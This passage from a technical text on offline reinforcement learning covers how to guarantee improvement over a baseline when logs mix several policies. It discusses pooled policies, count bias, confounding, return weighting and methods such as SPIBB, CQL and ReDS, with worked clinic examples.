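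When an organisation is deciding whether to replace its current policy, the relevant baseline is that policy. Suppose its policies were worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in three successive years, with equal amounts of data from each. A new policy worth 0.62 would beat their average of 0.6, but replacing the current policy with it would lower performance by 0.08. If the organisation introduced its current policy only last month, the log may contain very little data about it.

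### The pooled policy

An analyst who ignores the mixture and counts actions per state ends up with the average source as the comparator, provided the counts use the right weights. Let wᵢ be the share of trajectories from source i, and let dᵢ(x) be the expected discounted number of times that this source visits state x in a trajectory. A visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The list of these visit frequencies for every state-action pair is the policy's occupancy measure. Source i contributes wᵢ dᵢ(x) visits to state x, and in a fraction πᵢ(a | x) of them it takes action a. The overall share of action a in state x is therefore

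π_pool(a | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(x) πᵢ(a | x) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(x).

This pooled policy mixes the sources in proportions that differ from state to state, because a source has more influence in the states it visits more often. In the clinic, each group treats half of the mild patients, so the pooled policy gives each drug to half of them. Of the 450 patients who return, 250 are from the alternative-first group, so the pooled policy gives severe patients the standard drug with probability 250/450, or 0.556.

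Under the pooled policy, a severe patient recovers with probability (125 + 40)/450 = 0.367, and the policy's performance is

0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.367 = 0.6985.

This is exactly the average of 0.725 and 0.672. If the analyst had weighted the two groups equally at the second visit, the result would have been 0.692.

Laroche and colleagues (2022) prove that for any policy, including one with memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes is the usual reference for the finite case, and the 2022 proof also covers infinite sets of states and actions. The theorem applies to a mixture of sources because the mixture behaves like a single policy with memory that picks a source at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

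For a finite process with γ below 1, the proof is short. Let d(x, a) be the discounted visits of the policy with memory, let d(x) be their sum over actions, and let p₀ be the distribution of the initial state. Every visit to a state x′ is either the start of a trajectory or the result of an earlier action, so

d(x′) = p₀(x′) + γ Σₓ Σₐ d(x, a) P(x′ | x, a).

This holds even for a policy with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. If we define a memoryless policy by π̃(a | x) = d(x, a)/d(x) and replace d(x, a) with d(x) π̃(a | x), we get the equation that the visits of π̃ must satisfy. For γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so π̃ visits each state-action pair as often as the original policy does. The two policies also have the same performance, because performance is the sum of d(x, a) R(x, a) over all pairs.

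The theorem also covers a policy that changed between trajectories. Laroche and colleagues list the policies used across the trajectories and consider a policy that picks from this list at random.

The trajectories can still differ. In Laroche and colleagues' example, one action returns to the same state and another ends the episode. A policy that repeats the first action exactly n times and then stops always produces trajectories of the same length. Its memoryless counterpart stops with a fixed probability at every step, so its trajectories vary in length. In the clinic, 11 percent of patients under the pooled policy would receive the standard drug at both visits, although no patient in the log did.

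### Plain or discounted counts

The earlier estimate of an unknown baseline used plain counts, N(x, a)/N(x). For a single memoryless policy, plain and discounted counts lead to the same probabilities as the log grows, because the policy behaves the same way at every step. For a mixture they can lead to different policies. Laroche and colleagues note that plain counts are then biased, and they replace the estimate with

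π̂(a | x) = Σₖ γ^(tₖ) 1(xₖ = x, aₖ = a) / Σₖ γ^(tₖ) 1(xₖ = x),

where k runs over all logged decisions, tₖ is the step within the trajectory, and 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

An automated telephone line shows how large the bias can be. At each turn, the line either transfers the caller to an employee, for a reward of 1, or asks another question. One script transfers every caller immediately, so its value is 1. A second script transfers with probability 0.1 at each turn, so its value is 0.526 when γ = 0.9. If each script handles half of the calls, the average value per call is 0.763.

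The second script makes ten decisions per call on average and the first makes one, so transfers are 2 of every 11 decisions in plain counts, or 18 percent. A policy that transfers with this probability has a performance of 0.690. Discounted counts give less weight to the second script's late decisions, which raises the transfer probability to 24 percent and the performance to 0.763. A new policy that matched the plain-count policy would be 0.073 worse than the average source, even with the allowed loss set to zero.

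The bias disappears if the state includes the step number, because all visits to a state then have the same discount, which cancels in the ratio. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this approach for trajectories of fixed length, with a separate set of action probabilities for each step. However, adding the step number splits each state into many, so fewer pairs reach the threshold N∧. In the clinic, plain counts were already correct because mild patients appear only at the first visit and severe patients only at the second.

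### When the state leaves something out

The theorem assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the recorded state and the action. A task with two decisions shows why this matters. Each decision is left or right, and the reward at the end is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Sources A and B contribute 500 trajectories each. A always plays left-left and B always plays right-right, so both earn 1.

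Suppose the recorded state contains only the step number, so the pooled policy chooses left half the time at both steps. Its second action matches its first only by chance, so it earns 0.5 on average, even though every trajectory in the log earned 1. An algorithm guaranteed only to match this pooled policy could earn half as much as either source policy.

In the log, the reward was always 1 whether the second action was left or right, and a larger log would contain the same pattern. The estimated model M̂ therefore assigns a value of 1 to every policy, including one that plays left and then right, whose true value is 0. Each action has 500 observations at each step, so SPIBB treats all of them as well known and does not favor a good policy over this one.

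If the state also records the first action, pooling the data does not lower the return. The pooled policy still starts with left or right at random, but it then always repeats its first action, so it earns 1. The log contains no mismatched actions, so the pooled policy gives them a probability of zero, which SPIBB copies.

It is hard to know what to record. An analyst cannot tell from the log that the first action affects the reward, because no trajectory contains a mismatch between the two actions. The only visible sign is their perfect correlation. An analyst who finds such a correlation and is not sure that the state is complete should therefore add earlier actions to it.

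In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) apply a similar fix to a single baseline with memory. They consider processes in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state, and represent the baseline as a controller with a finite number of memory nodes. The current node and observation together determine the action probabilities, and the node changes after each step by a fixed rule. If the log records the node along with the observation, and the memory captures everything relevant about the past, the pairs of node and observation form an ordinary Markov decision process on which SPIBB can run.

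In a mixture, the source's label would serve as a memory node that never changes. When the labels are missing, the analyst can record recent observations and actions instead, but this adds many states. With 25 observations, remembering one previous observation gives up to 26 × 25 = 650 states. SPIBB's original bound for an allowed loss of 0.1 would rise from 33 million to about 590 million observations per state-action pair. Simão and colleagues derive a tighter bound that uses the structure of the enlarged process. In their experiments on three standard problems, the method reliably improved on the baseline, even where a finite memory is not sufficient in general.

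### What the safety proof loses

Laroche and colleagues use the occupancy theorem to extend SPIBB's guarantee to data from several policies. They add a third part to the two-part comparison with an estimated baseline to account for the difference in performance between the source policies and the pooled policy. The theorem shows that this difference is zero. They control the other two parts as before and conclude that the extension does not weaken the guarantee.

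The third part is zero, but one of the others depends on more than the occupancy measure because it uses SPIBB's guarantee, whose proof needs samples of whole options under the baseline. In a mixed log, what follows an action depends on which policy took it. All severe patients who started on the standard drug then received the alternative, whereas the pooled policy would give 56 percent of them the standard drug again.

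*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) draws the same distinction for expected future visits. Data from several policies give the average of those policies' future visits, which can differ from the future visits of the average policy. The occupancy theorem guarantees that the two are equal when visits are counted from the start of a trajectory, but not when they are counted from a later state.

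For SPIBB, the damage is probably limited because the pooled policy's probabilities are plain counts from the same log. If 1,000 mild patients received a drug and 400 returned, the log contains at least 400 decisions for severe patients. An action that occurs only once among those decisions has a probability of at most 1/400, so its estimate can have little effect on the value of the drug at the first visit. In the earlier referral example, the baseline gave the rare action a probability of 1, which is impossible with plain counts from that log. The low probability makes a large error less likely, but it does not replace the missing step of the proof.

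Methods that average logged returns have a more serious problem, because they can favor the worse action. In the mixed clinic, the standard drug is better for mild patients at the first visit, whatever happens at the second. If a severe patient has value V, the standard drug is worth 0.6 + 0.36V and the alternative 0.5 + 0.45V, which is less for every V up to 1. Yet patients who started on the alternative had an average return of 0.725, compared with 0.672 for those who started on the standard drug. The standard drug's average is lower because patients who started on it were treated worse at the second visit.

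DPRL, Sharma and colleagues' method that defers to physicians when data are scarce, would make this mistake. With N∧ = 300, it recommends the alternative to every mild patient, since that drug has 500 observations and its average return exceeds the overall average of 0.6985. No action for severe patients reaches the threshold, so DPRL leaves their treatment to the physicians. If the two groups of physicians are equally likely to treat them, the value for severe patients is 0.35, and the overall policy is worth 0.6575, which is 0.041 below the average source. Multiplying both the log size and the threshold by a thousand would give the same result. The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB also relies on average returns and has the same weakness.

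### Data from a policy that was still learning

The policies may also depend on one another. An organisation that updates its policy every month, or a learning algorithm, chooses each new policy based on earlier results. The trajectories are then not independent, but the guarantee for an estimated baseline assumes they are.

Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, show that estimates of single transitions remain largely reliable when data are collected adaptively. They imagine a separate tape for each combination of step, state and action, filled with independently drawn next states before logging starts. Each time the logging policy takes that action in that state at that step, the next entry on the tape becomes the next state. The policy affects how many entries are used, but not their contents. The next-state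 frequencies in the first *n* entries, for any fixed *n*, are therefore averages of independent draws.

The number of entries is not fixed, though, because the policy may stop after good or bad luck. Madhow and colleagues therefore make the error limit hold for every possible count at once, which multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by n, the largest possible count. This increases the data requirement moderately. In the problem with 25 states, plain optimization needed 8.2 million observations of every pair for an allowed loss of 0.1. If a single pair can have up to a billion observations, the logarithm grows from 25.6 to 46.3 and the requirement rises to about 14.8 million.

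Stopping after bad luck can still bias an estimate. Suppose a drug cures half of all patients, and a clinic tries it on one patient, then on a second only if the first is cured. The final success rate in the log is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because the clinic stops after an unlucky first result, but follows a lucky one with another trial that can correct it. This reduces the problem of the lucky action described at the start, since an action that looks too good is likely to be tried again, unless the luck comes near the end of the log.

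Madhow and colleagues looked for this bias in simulations with UCB-VI, an algorithm that favors actions whose values are still uncertain. They ran it 10,000 times and paired each dataset with a second one, made by collecting fresh trajectories with the same policies. The results suggested a negative bias, especially in estimates of a poor policy's value, but the confidence intervals included zero. The size of the errors was indistinguishable between the original and paired datasets.

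They also prove that good coverage on average is not enough. Their counterexample is a logging process that explores well with probability one half and badly otherwise. For any estimation method, there is a case in which the estimate is wrong by more than 0.5 with probability above one quarter. Reliable estimation depends on how often each state-action pair actually occurs in the log, and SPIBB's threshold suits such data because it uses these counts.

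Importance weighting performs worse because a learning algorithm gradually stops taking actions that seem poor, so their probabilities approach zero. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) describes how this sharply increases the variance of weighted estimates. If an action has a probability of one in 10,000, a single trajectory containing it can receive a weight of up to 10,000 and dominate the estimate.

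### Decisions based on unrecorded information

None of this helps if the physicians based their decisions on something that affects the outcome but that the log doesn't record, such as how strong a patient looked. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) cites studies of hormone replacement therapy as a warning. Observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent. In a parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because the women receiving it had a dangerously higher rate of heart disease.

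Their method keeps the aim of doing no worse than a baseline, but it takes the baseline from the user, for example the current standard of care. The user also has to state how strongly unrecorded factors may have influenced the choice of treatment. Let p be the probability of a patient's treatment given the recorded information, and p* the true probability, which may also depend on factors that predict the outcome. The user chooses a limit Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that

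1/Γ ≤ [ p*/(1 − p*) ] / [ p/(1 − p) ] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2 and p = 0.5, the true probability p* can lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so each patient's importance weight, 1/p*, lies between 1.5 and 3. The method searches for the policy that performs best relative to the baseline under the least favorable weights in this range.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and half of them received each drug. On the alternative 60 of 100 recovered, and on the standard drug 50 of 100. The baseline gives everyone the standard drug. At Γ = 2, the worst case for the alternative gives the recovered patients a weight of 1.5 and the others 3, for a recovery rate of 90/210, or 43 percent. The best case for the standard drug is 67 percent. Switching could therefore do harm, and the method keeps the baseline. In general the comparison is between

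60/(60 + 40Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ),

and the alternative wins only if Γ is below √1.5, or about 1.22. This corresponds to true probabilities between 45 and 55 percent. More patients with the same recovery rates would not change this limit, because it does not come from sampling error.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the new policy is no worse than the baseline apart from a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. The guarantee requires that the baseline be among the policies the method can choose, that every treatment have at least some minimum probability for every patient, and that the true confounding stay within Γ. The analyst cannot confirm this last condition from the log. To choose Γ, the analyst can measure how much the treatment probabilities change when a recorded factor, such as age, is left out, and then judge whether the missing factor could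 matter as much.

The choice of baseline affects the result. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the policy with the best worst-case outcome from the one with the best worst-case gain over a baseline. The two can differ only when there is hidden confounding. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops a more precise estimator for the same kind of problem and adds a high-probability bound on the comparison with the baseline. In its simulations, only this estimator remained robust as confounding grew stronger.

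Kallus and Zhou's method handles only one decision per patient, so it does not cover the clinic's two visits. An unrecorded sign of strength could influence the choice of drug at both visits and the patient's chance of returning for the second, so the uncertainty about the first visit would carry over to the second.

### What a mixed log adds

When the recorded state is complete, data from several policies can be better than data from one. If either group of physicians had collected the log alone, SPIBB could not have improved on that group's policy, because each group uses only one drug at each visit. The combined log contains at least 200 observations of each drug at each visit. With N∧ = 10, this is enough for SPIBB to compare the drugs at both visits, and it chooses the standard drug each time. The resulting policy has a value of 0.780, which is higher than either group's, although no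 patient in the log received the standard drug at both visits.

The bound of Madhow and colleagues explains why the absence of such patients does not matter. Apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the error in a policy's estimated performance is the sum over all pairs of

(how often the policy visits the pair) × √(variance of the next state's value / number of observations).

The identity of the logging policies does not appear. For the policy that gives the standard drug twice, the sum is about 0.02, less than half that policy's advantage over the better group.

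Pooling also helps rare actions reach the threshold, provided each action works the same way at every source. If a drug cures 80 percent of patients in one region and 20 percent in another, with equal numbers of records, the pooled estimate is 50 percent, which is wrong for both.

Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, seek a compromise between pooling everyone's data and learning from each person separately. They assume that people belong to unknown subgroups within which actions have the same effects, and fit a shared model with a hidden variable for each person. The data then need to cover a target policy only on average within a subgroup, so one person's records can fill the gaps in another's.

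Data that covers actions unevenly can also be useful. UCB1, an algorithm for repeated choices, tries inferior actions less and less often, so its log violates the common requirement that every action make up a fixed share of the data. In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, Zhang and Sinclair (2026) prove that such a log can still speed up later learning, even if the environment has changed slightly. However, their learner can keep experimenting and correct its mistakes, which an analyst with only a fixed log cannot do.

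## Learning from data of uneven quality

In the mixed clinic, SPIBB could ignore how often the physicians chose each drug because both drugs had enough observations. A robot's continuous states almost never recur, so researchers replace counts with neural networks. Most of their methods keep the new policy close to the pooled policy. The pooled policy is only as good as the average source, so if most trajectories are poor, these methods keep the new policy close to poor behavior.

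### The cost of staying close

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, lowers the estimated value of each action by α(π(a | x)/π_b(a | x) − 1), as Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*. Here π_b is the pooled policy and α sets the strength of the constraint. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the penalty in a state is

D(π, π_b) = Σₐ (π(a | x) − π_b(a | x))² / π_b(a | x).

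Suppose a state has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and the good action makes up a share b of the data. The policy that maximizes value minus αD takes the good action with probability b + b(1 − b)/(2α), capped at 1. With α = 0.2, the policy always takes the good action if b = 0.5, but only 32.5 percent of the time if b = 0.1, even though the estimated values are the same.

Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus give a statistical justification for the penalty in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The standard error of an action's estimated value is proportional to 1/√(N(x)π_b(a | x)), where N(x) is the number of visits to x, because a rare action has few observations. Shifting probability between actions therefore introduces an error whose variance is proportional to (π − π_b)²/π_b, divided by N(x). To limit this error, they require the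 new probability of every action to lie between fixed multiples of the old one, for example 0.5 and 1.5. An action with a probability of 10 percent can then rise to at most 15 percent.

Neither rule accounts for N(x), the number of visits to x. A share of 10 percent is 10 observations after 100 visits but 10,000 after 100,000, when little caution is needed. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB use counts, so their constraints loosen as the log grows.

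*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result that fits this account, using datasets from policies that blend the optimal policy with noise in known proportions. When noise and complexity were low to moderate, both plain imitation and implicit Q-learning (IQL), another common method, performed about as well as the policy that generated the data.

### One setting for every state

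The right amount of caution also differs between states. As an example, Singh and colleagues note that nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but drivers merge onto a highway in very different ways, some of them dangerous. They call such data heteroskedastic, a statistical term for data that varies more in some places than in others.

A maze of wide rooms and narrow corridors illustrates the problem. In the corridors, the logged policies always move toward the goal. In the rooms, they mix random moves with a policy that heads away from the goal 80 percent of the time. CQL and a method that imitates high-value actions both got stuck in the rooms, where they copied the data too closely. With weaker constraints, both methods ran into the corridor walls.

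The formula above shows why no single α works. Suppose the right action makes up 5 percent of the data in a room and 99 percent in a corridor. The right action is better by 1 in the room, but an estimation error makes the wrong action look better by 1 in the corridor.

| α | Right action in the room | Wrong action in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.028 | 90% | 19% |

At the weaker setting, the policy would get through a corridor of five cells without a mistake only 36 percent of the time.

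Singh and colleagues measure the unevenness by comparing pairs of states x₁ and x₂ that the new policy visits:

C = E[ ( √(D(x₁)/μ(x₁)) − √(D(x₂)/μ(x₂)) )² ],

where μ(x) is the share of the data in state x. For a policy that always acts correctly, D is 19 in the room and 0.01 in the corridor. If the two states are equally common, C is about 18. If the right action made up 5 percent of the data in both states, C would be zero, although the policy would be even further from the data overall.

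Under their theorem, a larger C requires a larger α to meet the safety criterion of keeping the loss within ζ, and a larger α lowers the limit on improvement over the pooled policy. This holds even for the best possible α, which an analyst could not identify from the log.

### Weighting trajectories by their returns

One remedy is to change the pooled policy itself. Hong and colleagues sample trajectory i, with return Gᵢ, in proportion to the weight

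wᵢ = exp(Gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ/τ),

after rescaling the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A small temperature τ concentrates the weight on the best trajectories, and a large one approaches equal weights. Any offline algorithm can then train on the sample. The effect is the same as if a different mixture of policies had collected the log, with an average performance of Σ wᵢ ρ(πᵢ, M*), where πᵢ is the policy behind trajectory i.

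In an environment without randomness, a trajectory's return equals the performance of its action sequence, so the weights favor policies that are actually better. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, 1/Σw². The table shows both effects for 90 trajectories with a return of 0.2 and 10 with a return of 0.9.

| Temperature τ | Performance of the weighted pooled policy | Effective number of trajectories | Error bound for cloning, relative to equal weights |
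|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.27 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 42 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.2 |

At τ = 0.1, the comparator has more than tripled in value, but the analyst has to estimate its action probabilities from the equivalent of 10 trajectories.

The last column corrects an error in Hong and colleagues' appendix. They adapt Simão and colleagues' bound on the loss from estimating an unknown baseline, replacing the number of trajectories N in its denominator with N²Σw². With equal weights, this equals N, as it should. But Σw² rises as more weight falls on a few trajectories, so the printed bound becomes tighter. If all the weight were on one of 100 trajectories, the denominator would be 10,000, as if there were 10,000 equally weighted trajectories.

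McDiarmid's inequality gives the correct form. If replacing trajectory i can change an estimate by at most cᵢ, the estimate deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). In a weighted average, cᵢ is proportional to wᵢ, so the error grows with √(Σw²), and 1/Σw² should replace N. In the example with τ = 0.1, the printed bound is too small by a factor of 10. The paper's separate inequality for the weighted performance has Σw² in the right place, but its exponent lacks a minus sign.

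Hong and colleagues tested weighting on four simulated robots. In each dataset, 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent of the data came from either an expert or a policy a third as good, and the rest came from a random policy. Each result is the average of five training runs, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table shows the results for behavioral cloning on two of the robots.

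| Robot and share of expert data | Equal weights | Best 10% of trajectories only | Return weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Hopper, 10% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| Hopper, 50% | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Half-cheetah, 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Half-cheetah, 10% | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Half-cheetah, 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Imitating the hopper data with equal weights scored only 0.04, even when half the data came from the expert. The spread of returns that Hong and colleagues report for this dataset implies that only 2 or 3 percent of its trajectories came from the expert. This is probably because a random hopper soon falls over, which ends the trajectory, so the other half of the data consists of thousands of short failures. Almost all the data near the start of a trajectory therefore come from the random policy, and the cloned policy falls before it reaches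 states where most of the data come from the expert.

Keeping only the best 10 percent of trajectories worked for the half-cheetah when 10 percent of the data came from the expert. The filter let in random trajectories when there was less expert data and discarded good ones when there was more. Weighting needs no cutoff, but it also achieved little on these two robots when 1 percent of the data came from the expert.

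Weighting also helped CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an ordinary learning algorithm. The gains were largest when a few returns lay far above the average. On 30 standard datasets with plenty of good trajectories, weighting made little difference.

### When a high return is luck

In a random environment, a high return may reflect luck instead of skill. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a coin toss that pays 1 or 0. Suppose the log contains 50 trajectories of each, and half the tosses won. With τ = 0.1, return weighting gives the coin toss 96 percent of the total weight, because only the winning tosses return more than 0.6. The weighted average return is 0.99, but the true performance of the weighted policy is 0.50, lower than the unweighted policy's 0.55. A larger log would give the same result.

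In the mixed clinic, the same weighting raises the performance of the pooled policy from 0.6985 to 0.724, because patients on the better drug recover more often and so receive more weight. But the weighted average return is again 0.99, and the weighted data overstate the effects of the drugs. Among mild patients on the standard drug, the weighted recovery rate is 95 percent instead of 60. An analyst who uses such weights should apply them only to the comparator's action probabilities and compute the estimated model from the unweighted log. SPIBB reached 0.780 in this clinic without any weighting.

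Hong and colleagues also propose advantage weighting, which weights each trajectory according to its return minus the return predicted from its initial state. This corrects for a lucky start, such as a patient arriving in good condition, but not for later luck.

They tested both versions on three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10 percent of the time, and both still did better than equal weights. However, these results give little evidence of how the versions would perform on problems like the clinic's, because many small disturbances largely average out over a long trajectory, whereas in the clinic one recovery determines the whole return.

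Even without luck, one weight per trajectory is coarse. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that a trajectory can have good decisions in some phases and bad ones in others. In the clinic, the alternative-first physicians chose the worse drug at the first visit and the better one at the second, so a single weight raises or lowers the influence of both choices together.

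Weighting individual actions by their estimated advantage avoids this. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) gives such weights as the reason offline reinforcement learning tends to beat pure imitation when poor data are abundant. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses advantages to pick out good segments of trajectories. However, because advantages are estimates, a lucky outcome can inflate them too.

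*Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) scores each transition by its relevance to a small set of better data and trains on the most valuable trajectories first. This improved results on simulated robots, but the analyst must already know which data are better.

### Limiting the actions instead of their frequencies

A support constraint allows the new policy to take any action that the data contain for the current state, with any probability. In the maze, such a policy could always take the right action in a room, even if that action is rare in the data, but would still have to follow the data in the corridors.

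Taken literally, this rule does not protect against the action that looked good by chance, because the clinic's single example of the alternative drug would be enough to allow prescribing it to every severe patient. SPIBB's count threshold prevents this by requiring a minimum number of examples.

Singh and colleagues approximate a support constraint for neural networks without exact counts. CQL lowers the values of actions that the new policy favors and raises the values of logged actions, so it also raises the values of bad actions that are common in the data. ReDS, their variant of CQL, trains a second network to find logged actions with low estimated advantages. It then splits the downward pressure equally between those actions and the new policy's actions.

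ReDS reached the goal in 80 percent of runs in the maze. Singh and colleagues also created new datasets for a simulated four-legged robot in larger mazes. The randomness of the logged actions varies by region in the "noisy" sets, while the preferred direction varies by region in the "biased" sets. The table also includes two robot arm tasks with camera images.

| Task | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
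| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 45 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting into bins, harder data | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The gains are largest where the data are most uneven, as expected from the theory. On an easier version of the sorting task, with less uneven data, the two methods scored almost the same (31.2 and 31.4). The maze results average only three training runs, and for every method Singh and colleagues picked the best version by testing it in the true environment. Two earlier support-constraint methods scored zero in all four mazes, so using a support constraint does not by itself explain the success of ReDS.

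### Separating the sources

An analyst who can tell the sources apart can use the best one as the comparator, but even hundreds of trajectories from each may not be enough to identify it. In the mixed clinic, applying Hoeffding's inequality to both groups, with a total failure probability of 0.05, gives a margin of 0.066 for each. The groups' averages of 0.725 and 0.672 differ by less than that, so the intervals overlap. Training on one group alone would lose the advantage of the combined log, so it is better to separate the sources for the comparison but pool their data to estimate the drugs' effects, provided the drugs work the same way across sources.

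Without labels, a model has to infer the sources of the data. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) assumes that one policy controls each trajectory, and gives each trajectory a code that changes how a shared network maps states to actions. The paper warns that a model may group trajectories by the states or actions they contain rather than by policy. For example, a physician who sees many severely ill patients may prescribe more of one drug than a colleague with the same policy. Grouping by return would also be unreliable, because a poor policy can get a high return by luck.

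Data sources can also differ in which patients they cover. *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (Carranza and Athey, 2024) addresses this case for problems with a single decision. Carranza and Athey assume each record is labeled with its source, and they estimate treatment probabilities and outcomes separately for each source. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across mixtures of the sources, where regret is the policy's shortfall from the best available policy for a given mixture.

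A policy with the smallest worst-case regret across data sources is not necessarily a safe improvement for every source. Suppose drug X cures 80 percent of patients at hospital A and 30 percent at hospital B, drug Y cures 50 percent at both, and 20 percent of the data come from A. X cures 40 percent of patients in the pooled data, so an analyst who ignored the sources would choose Y for everyone. Giving everyone Y falls 30 percentage points short of the best policy at A, while giving everyone X falls only 20 points short at B, so X has the smaller worst-case regret. But if hospital B currently uses Y, switching to X would lower its cure rate from 50 to 30 percent.

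### Larger networks

In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for the trouble with mixed data. They created a benchmark called MOOD, with 15 tasks for four simulated bodies. They trained agents on different tasks, such as standing, walking and running, and kept a random tenth of each agent's experience. They then combined the data for each body and recalculated the rewards for one target task. Each combined dataset contains all the data from the target task, data from the other tasks and, in most cases, data from an agent rewarded for exploring.

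Adding data made performance worse, although it should not have. The table shows total scores over the four bodies, where 100 per body corresponds to the best trajectory in the data. AWAC imitates logged actions in proportion to their estimated advantage.

| Method | Target task only, small networks | All tasks, small networks | All tasks, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 360 | 285 | 373 |
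| AWAC | 356 | 276 | 356 |
| TD3+BC | 327 | 276 | 370 |

With small networks, scores fell by 21, 22 and 15 percent. Cetin and colleagues report 26.5, 28.7 and 18.3 percent, apparently because they divide by the lower score. The drop was largest on the humanoid, where IQL fell from 75 to 26. The large networks, whose policy has five layers of 1,024 units instead of two layers of 256, recovered the whole loss.

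Cetin and colleagues tested three other explanations in the same study, which involved more than 50,000 experiments. To check for excessive caution, they drew 50 actions from the trained policy and used the one with the highest estimated value. This helped a four-legged robot but lowered IQL's score on the humanoid from 92 to 81. Training five value networks instead of two helped slightly, and reducing the variance of the advantage weights did not help.

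They also claim that larger networks with equal weights match Hong and colleagues' trajectory weighting on datasets with 90 percent random data. Their results support this only for IQL. With a larger network, IQL scored 501 in total over six datasets, compared with 478 for weighted IQL with a smaller network. TD3+BC scored at most 327 with large networks, compared with 475 with weighting. Network size explains much of the loss from adding other tasks, but a larger network does not replace weighting when most of the data are poor.

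Later studies still find such losses. *FOVA* (2025), which studies organisations that train a joint policy without sharing their data, reports that existing algorithms did significantly worse on data of mixed quality than on data of uniform quality. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) added artificial samples to a mix of 90 percent random and 10 percent expert data. The added samples consistently improved one of its base algorithms, which the paper attributes to the poor data restricting the policy less.

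*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) suggests that Cal-QL, a relative of CQL, was too conservative to use the rare high-return trajectories in one dataset. In another of the paper's experiments, Cal-QL's success depended strongly on the size of the dataset.

### Which remedies carry a guarantee

The methods for handling uneven data quality that work best on robots have no guarantee that applies to those experiments. Where a guarantee exists, the comparator policy varies by method.

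| Remedy | Guarantee | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Return weighting (Hong and colleagues) | Only in an environment without randomness, with an effective sample of 1/Σw² | The weighted pooled policy |
| Advantage weighting (Hong and colleagues) | The same, but the initial state may be random | The weighted pooled policy |
| Limits on probability ratios (Sarafian and colleagues) | Only if the estimated action values are exact | The policy behind the data |
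| ReDS (Singh and colleagues) | No limit on the loss | None |
| Minimizing worst-case regret (Carranza and Athey) | For single decisions, if every source tries every action in every situation and no hidden factor influences the choice | The best policy in a chosen class, for each mixture of sources |
| Larger networks (Cetin and colleagues) | None | None |

For return weighting, the guarantee also depends on the algorithm that trains on the weighted data. If that algorithm is SPIBB, the guarantee includes SPIBB's error term and relies on the unproven steps for estimated baselines and mixed logs. In a random environment, the analyst can still obtain a valid estimate of the comparator's performance by setting the weights without looking at the returns used in the estimate. For example, if the records name the physicians, the analyst can choose a weight for each physician from half of the patients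 and compute the weighted average return from the other half. This works because a physician's luck with the first half of the patients doesn't carry over to the second.

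## Guaranteeing improvement over a policy that did not collect the data

Every comparator so far has been either the policy that produced the log or a mixture of the policies that did. But the policy an organisation wants to beat may have collected none of the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm whose logged data come from activities other than the target task. Matching the policies that produced such data would be pointless. SPIBB's proof does not cover this case because it requires data collected by the comparator. The objective that Petrik and colleagues proposed in 2016 does not require such data, although they had a company's current strategy in mind as the comparator.

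### The smallest advantage across all candidate models

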